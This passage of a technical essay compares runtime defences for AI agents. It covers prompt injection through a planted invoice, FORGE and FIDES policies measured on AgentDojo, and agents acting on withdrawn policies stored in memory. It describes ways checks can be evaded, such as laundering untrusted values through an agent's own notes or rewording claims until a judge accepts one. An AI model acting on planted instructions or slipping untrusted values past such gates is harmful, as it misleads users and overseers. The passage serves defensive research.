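### When the judging model is wrong

If the judging model wrongly rejects a claim, the main effect is extra work, because the investigator has to find better evidence or reword the claim. If the investigator runs out of budget, Sauron marks the requirement as unmet. Running out of budget caused 2 of the 65 disagreements with the human graders. Sauron also rejects a claim if it can't read the judging model's reply.

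A wrong acceptance is harder to notice because it produces a receipt that looks sound. In one case, Sauron accepted a project milestone labelled "LLC filed" as support for a statement that a company's registration had been filed, but the human graders considered the statement unsupported.

Most of the 65 disagreements were about how to interpret the requirements. In 48 cases Sauron was stricter than the graders. It failed one report for giving a billing date as "May 22" because the requirement included the year, 2026. It was too lenient in six cases. One requirement was that a report state debt payments of $2,040, and Sauron accepted separate payments of $1,470 and $570 because they add up to that amount, but the graders did not. A judge that combines evidence can therefore accept a total that the report never states. Sanayei and colleagues do not report how often the model that judges support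 was wrong about individual claims, so the 65 disagreements do not measure that model's reliability.

The judging model that Hu and colleagues tested accepted 12% of unsupported claims and rejected 11.5% of supported ones. Rao and colleagues report that deep-research systems score between 78% and 94% for citation accuracy on one benchmark. For a rough estimate, suppose that 900 of a report's 1,000 citations support their claims. If its error rates were the same for research reports, the judge would reject 88 of the 100 bad citations and 103 of the 900 good ones. The share of bad citations in the report would fall from 10% to about 1.5%, but more than half of the rejected citations would have been good. Deleting every rejected claim would remove a lot of accurate material, so it would be better to ask the agent for a clearer source first.

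Retries create a risk of their own. If an agent keeps rewording an unsupported claim and the judge has a 12% chance of accepting each version, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is

$$1-(1-0.12)^5 \approx 47\%$$

This assumes the five decisions are independent, which is unlikely when the versions are similar, so the real figure is probably lower. A gate can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and requiring a new passage, not just new wording, after a rejection.

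## Evidence from untrusted or withdrawn sources

An agent can read a source, do exactly what it says and still be wrong, because some sources have no authority over the action. A stranger's invoice can clearly specify which bank account to pay, and a policy that a company withdrew last month can clearly permit sending customer data to outside vendors. A gate that requires the agent to read the source would allow both actions, and so would a check that the content supports the action.

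Two studies from 2026 cover these two situations. One judges the agent's actions, and the other filters what the agent reads.

### One payment under two policies

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate that applies written rules to each proposed tool call. FORGE stores the trace as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. One of its main uses is defending against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a document, email or web page that the agent will read.

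Suppose a user writes, "Check the plumber's invoice and pay the amount due to account 4417." The agent opens the emailed invoice, which lists an amount of $240 and a different account number. The agent ignores that number and proposes a call to pay $240 to account 4417. In the graph, arrows lead to this call from both the user's request and the invoice, because both were in the model's context (the text it works from) when it wrote the call.

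Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies. One comes from FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft. It forbids a consequential action $a$ once untrusted text has entered the context:

$$\text{allow}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no untrusted text in the context of } a$$

This policy blocks the payment, although the user supplied the account number.

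The other is FORGE's own provenance policy, which judges the arguments separately. Nobody can see inside the model which message the account number came from, so the policy looks for the number in trusted places. It calls a value "anchored" if it comes from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source. If the operator has registered payments as consequential, the policy makes four checks:

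1. The call names a recipient. Otherwise an empty field would pass the next check automatically.
2. The recipient is anchored. Here, 4417 appears in the user's request.
3. The user asked for this kind of action. Only the user's own words count, so the invoice can't supply consent.
4. The user's request or the operator's records authorise this particular target. This is stricter than the second check, because other trusted sources don't count.

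The payment passes all four checks. If the agent had used the account number on the invoice, the payment would have failed the second check, and both policies would have blocked it.

None of these checks covers the amount, which the invoice legitimately supplies. If the plumber's invoice said $2,400 instead of $240, the policy would still allow the payment. Catching that would take a spending limit or a comparison with the agreed price. The published rule also checks only whether the request contains the account number, so if a user wrote "pay 4417, not the old account 2093", both numbers would pass.

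Sometimes the user describes a target without naming it, as in "delete the largest file". Every file name in the folder listing has the same origin, so provenance can't show which one the user meant. FORGE therefore works out the largest file from the listing and requires the agent's choice to match. An agent could defeat this by deleting the largest file and listing the folder again, which would make the next file the largest. A further rule blocks a deletion if the largest file in any earlier listing was a different one.

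### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Palumbo and colleagues tested both policies with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. They repeated the 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs five times for each configuration. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. That alone reduced successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%, so even the first column reflects a partial defense.

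| With repeated user prompts | No runtime defence | Tool filter | FORGE, provenance policy | FORGE, FIDES policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 14.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 73.4% | 62.5% | 33.2% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 72.5% | 69.5% | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Mean runtime | 5.93 s | 6.40 s | 7.70 s | 10.18 s |

The two policies are about equally secure. The attack rates correspond to 43 and 30 successes in 4,745 attacked runs, but AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the forbidden calls. FORGE blocked every forbidden call in 33 of the 43 runs and 18 of the 30. In the remaining 10 and 12, the agent recommended an attacker's business in its final reply, which FORGE doesn't check.

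The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the FIDES policy, but task coverage was still a quarter lower than without a gate. The provenance policy blocked at least one action in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those. The FIDES policy blocked at least one action in 287 runs, and the agent completed the task in 10 of them.

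The tool filter is a simpler defence: a model reads the user's request and decides which tools the agent may use. It completed more tasks than FORGE and was faster, but let through more than three times as many attacks. It also can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. In the invoice example, the filter would have to allow the payment tool, and it wouldn't check who receives the money.

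### What the full FIDES system does differently

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because Palumbo and colleagues tested its policy without the planner that Costa and colleagues built around it. The full system hides untrusted results from the model. It stores the invoice under a name, and the model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the text. If the model needs a fact from the invoice, a second model without tools reads the invoice and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this general approach as keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

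The full system can also apply different rules to different arguments of the same tool call. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a message's recipient must come from a trusted context, but its text may depend on a web search. A similar rule could allow the payment to account 4417 with an amount taken from the hidden invoice. With the policy enforced, the full planner completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o than a basic planner that hides nothing, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

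Hiding untrusted text doesn't work for every task. If a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know what to do. The untrusted text is then in its context, and the strict policy applies again.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, also recommend judging each argument separately. In their example, an agent summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss, and the page should determine the email's body but never its recipient. Their gate, PACT, assigns each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. When they removed the roles in a controlled test, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 100% to 40%, with no gain in security.

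They also compared PACT with FIDES, and got nearly the opposite result from Palumbo and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini, their version of FIDES completed 55.7% of AgentDojo tasks, close to the 59.8% completed without a defence, but it stopped no more attacks than having no defence. The two teams evidently tested quite different versions of FIDES. Both studies are therefore better evidence about how finely a policy should judge an action than about Microsoft's FIDES itself.

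### Where the extra time goes

Mean runtime rose by 30% with the provenance policy and 72% with the FIDES policy:

$$\frac{7.70}{5.93} \approx 1.30, \qquad \frac{10.18}{5.93} \approx 1.72$$

The decisions themselves take almost no time. In a separate test on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. Fan and colleagues report that 99% of PACT's checks took under 272 microseconds.

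Most of the delay probably comes from what the agent does after a refusal. The provenance policy refused something in 1,726 of 5,230 runs, and the FIDES policy did so in 3,032. If refusals caused all the extra time, each affected run took about 5 seconds longer under the provenance policy and 7 under the FIDES policy. The median runtime supports this explanation. It rose by only about 6% under the provenance policy, so most of the delay came from a minority of much slower runs.

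The effect on runtime and task success therefore depends more on the rules than on the software that enforces them. When FORGE enforced customer-service rules on τ²-bench, it blocked an action in only 10% of runs. Mean runtime changed by less than 7%, and task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

### The wrong value from a trusted source

Checking where a value came from doesn't help if a trusted source supplies the wrong one. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. No attacker is involved and the directory is trusted, but the user never authorised that recipient. FORGE's published rules would probably also allow this if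 the address were in the operator's records.

Ameur and colleagues built 50 test cases of this kind. A gate that checked only origins allowed all 50 wrong actions. Their own gate, which also compares each value with a record of what the user asked for, allowed none of them and completed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. A stricter check, which accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the request, also stopped all 50 wrong actions but rejected 16 legitimate tasks. In 13 of those, the request used a familiar name for a network address, and in the other 3 it used a familiar name for a person.

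In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct record of the user's intent. A deployed gate would have to extract it from the request, which is hard when the request is vague. In a separate test, the strict version of their gate completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests involving network addresses. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answers correctly.

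### Withdrawn policies in an agent's memory

The company's own old records also can't be relied on just because they come from a trusted source. Agents that work over weeks or months keep facts in a memory store and search it when a new question comes up. Many stores mark a replaced fact as invalid but keep it, which is useful for audits. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the fact.

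In one experiment, agents chose between a safe and an unsafe action using five memory systems that held a withdrawn policy and its replacement. Two setups returned the withdrawn policy with a mark that an application could read: Graphiti, and mem0 with a protective setting switched off. Agents using these two setups took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

The models had little chance of getting it right, because applications normally pass on a record's text without its mark. The model received two contradictory policies with nothing to show which was in force. The search also ranked the withdrawn policy first every time, which Shen and colleagues attribute to its more absolute wording. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the unsafe rate only to 37.2%.

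Removing marked records before the agent read anything reduced the rate of unsafe actions to zero. When mem0 was set to return expired records, agents took the unsafe action in 341 of 810 trials. With the default setting, which leaves those records out, they never did.

Checking where the policies came from would not have prevented any of this, since the organisation wrote both. Shen and colleagues distinguish a record's provenance from its validity at the time of reading, meaning whether it is still in force when the agent retrieves it. Claude Code's old rule about files that had changed since they were last read dealt with a similar problem.

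### The test with tools

Shen and colleagues also tested whether agents would carry out unsafe actions, as well as choose them, by giving them tools: a file reader, a shell, a way to send data out and an approved API. All were decoys that recorded each attempt but did nothing else. In each of four scenarios, a withdrawn policy allowed an action that the current policy prohibited. The actions were running arbitrary code, destroying data, sending out a secret and using the shell where an approved API existed.

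Nine models attempted each scenario ten times, for 360 runs under each of four conditions. The first condition had no defence. In the second, a filter removed records marked as withdrawn before the agent read them. In the third, a guard also acted before the agent read the records and, where there were no marks, looked for contradictory facts and withheld the older one. In the fourth, the agent could read everything, but a guardrail at the tool refused dangerous shell commands.

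| Runs out of 360 | No defence | Filter before reading | Guard before reading | Guardrail at the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used a dangerous tool | 62 | 8 | 8 | 62 |
| Agent read the secret | 18 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Agent sent the secret out | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Shen and colleagues treat the 8 remaining runs as the baseline because the agent broke the current policy in those runs without seeing a withdrawn one. The guardrail was statistically indistinguishable from no defence. It refused a command in only 9 runs, and even if it had prevented the dangerous action in all 9, it would have missed 53 of the 62 runs.

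The guardrail failed because it checked for dangerous commands, and most of what the withdrawn policies encouraged did not look dangerous. In the scenario with the approved API, for example, an ordinary shell command is a violation only because the current policy requires the API. The guardrail received the command but no information about which policy was in force, so it failed without the agents evading it.

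Shen and colleagues conclude that records have to be checked before the agent reads them. The tool test doesn't fully establish this, because the guardrail at the tool had less information than the early filter. A gate that compared each call with the current policy might have done much better. Their main experiment tested a late check more fairly, using a filter that judged the agent's chosen action and had the text of the withdrawn policies. Agents still took the unsafe action in 18.1% of trials, compared with none when the records were removed before the agent read them. The evidence therefore favors early filtering here, though a more accurate late check could narrow the gap.

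### Matching the check to the source

The two cases call for different checks because the agent needs the invoice but not the withdrawn policy. It can't pay the amount due without information from the invoice, so the check has to happen when the agent acts, and it has to accept the amount from the invoice while rejecting the account number. A withdrawn policy should not influence any current action, so removing the whole record before the agent reads it is simpler than checking each argument of an action, which would add work without any benefit.

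An agent may still need a withdrawn policy, for example to help an auditor find out what the policy was in March. The guard that Shen and colleagues built returns withheld records separately, with the reason for withholding them, so the application can still show them. A filter applied when the agent reads a policy can't catch a later withdrawal, so it is worth checking again that the policy is still in force before an irreversible action.

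### When the record of origins is wrong

FORGE's guarantee depends on an accurate graph. Palumbo and colleagues point out that an extra arrow makes the gate stricter than necessary, and that a missing arrow means the policy is applied to an incomplete history. If the graph lacked the arrow from the invoice to the payment, for instance, FORGE would not treat the payment as influenced by untrusted text, and its rule about anchored recipients would not apply. The payment might still be blocked, because the rules about what the user asked for would still apply.

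Origins are hard to record automatically. On 20 real tools, the automatic version of PACT identified the origin of values correctly 77.4% of the time and the role of arguments 87.1% of the time. Fan and colleagues designed it to choose the more cautious label when unsure, and mistakes about roles mostly caused it to block legitimate actions. But when Ameur and colleagues had software infer the roles of 150 arguments from other companies' tools, it missed 25.9% of the arguments that determine whom or what an action affects. A gate would skip its strict check for those arguments. Developers can avoid many of these mistakes by declaring each argument's role when they write the tool, as Ameur and colleagues did in their main tests.

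Copying can also make an untrusted value look trusted. An agent might save the account number from the invoice in its notes and read it back later, when it appears to come from the agent's own records. When Fan and colleagues turned off PACT's tracking of origins across steps, the share of attacks it blocked fell from 100% to 80%. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a related rule that a value gains no authority from reappearing in the history if it first appeared in a tool result that prompted the agent to act. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats a value as hostile if it cannot identify the value's source. This is safe, but any gap in the record may then block a legitimate action.

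### When the record of withdrawals is wrong

A filter can only remove records that have been marked as withdrawn. Shen and colleagues also gave the memory systems plain text stating a policy change and left them to infer that the old policy no longer applied. Graphiti recorded the withdrawal in 4 of 9 scenarios, Zep, which is built on the same engine, in 6, and three other systems in none. Zep also doesn't show the mark to applications, so they can't filter on it. Companies that rely on a filter should have the person who withdraws a policy mark the old record directly.

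Their guard checks for contradictions to fill these gaps, but on Zep it caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn facts. Across all the systems, when the change was stated only in plain text, it also withheld 22 of 132 facts that were still current. When an early version couldn't determine which of two conflicting policies was older, it used their order in the search results. With one store, it removed the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, and the unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100%. The guard now keeps both policies and reports the conflict so that a person can resolve it, but an agent that acts before then still has to guess which policy is current.

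Wrongly marking a policy as withdrawn can be as harmful as failing to mark one that has been withdrawn. If the policy permitted an action, the agent may refuse legitimate work, which somebody will probably notice. If it prohibited an action, the agent loses the only text forbidding that action.

An agent's own notes can also lead later agents to follow a withdrawn policy. Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had acted on a withdrawn policy and saved the agent's decision to the store as a current record. Later agents took the unsafe action in 72–83% of runs even with the filter on, because nothing marked the note as invalid. When Graphiti was used to select what to save, it discarded most of the notes, and the rate was 8–13%. A store could prevent this by linking each note to the policy it was based on, as FORGE links events in its graph, and withdrawing both together.

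A second agent that reads the same store is a poor safeguard. Shen and colleagues had a second agent review the first agent's work by asking its own question about what the policy required. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had acted unsafely, the reviewer chose the same unsafe action. When the filter applied to every agent's reads, neither agent chose the unsafe action in any of 810 runs. If only the first agent's reads are filtered, the reviewer can still retrieve the withdrawn policy and may recommend the unsafe action that the first agent avoided.
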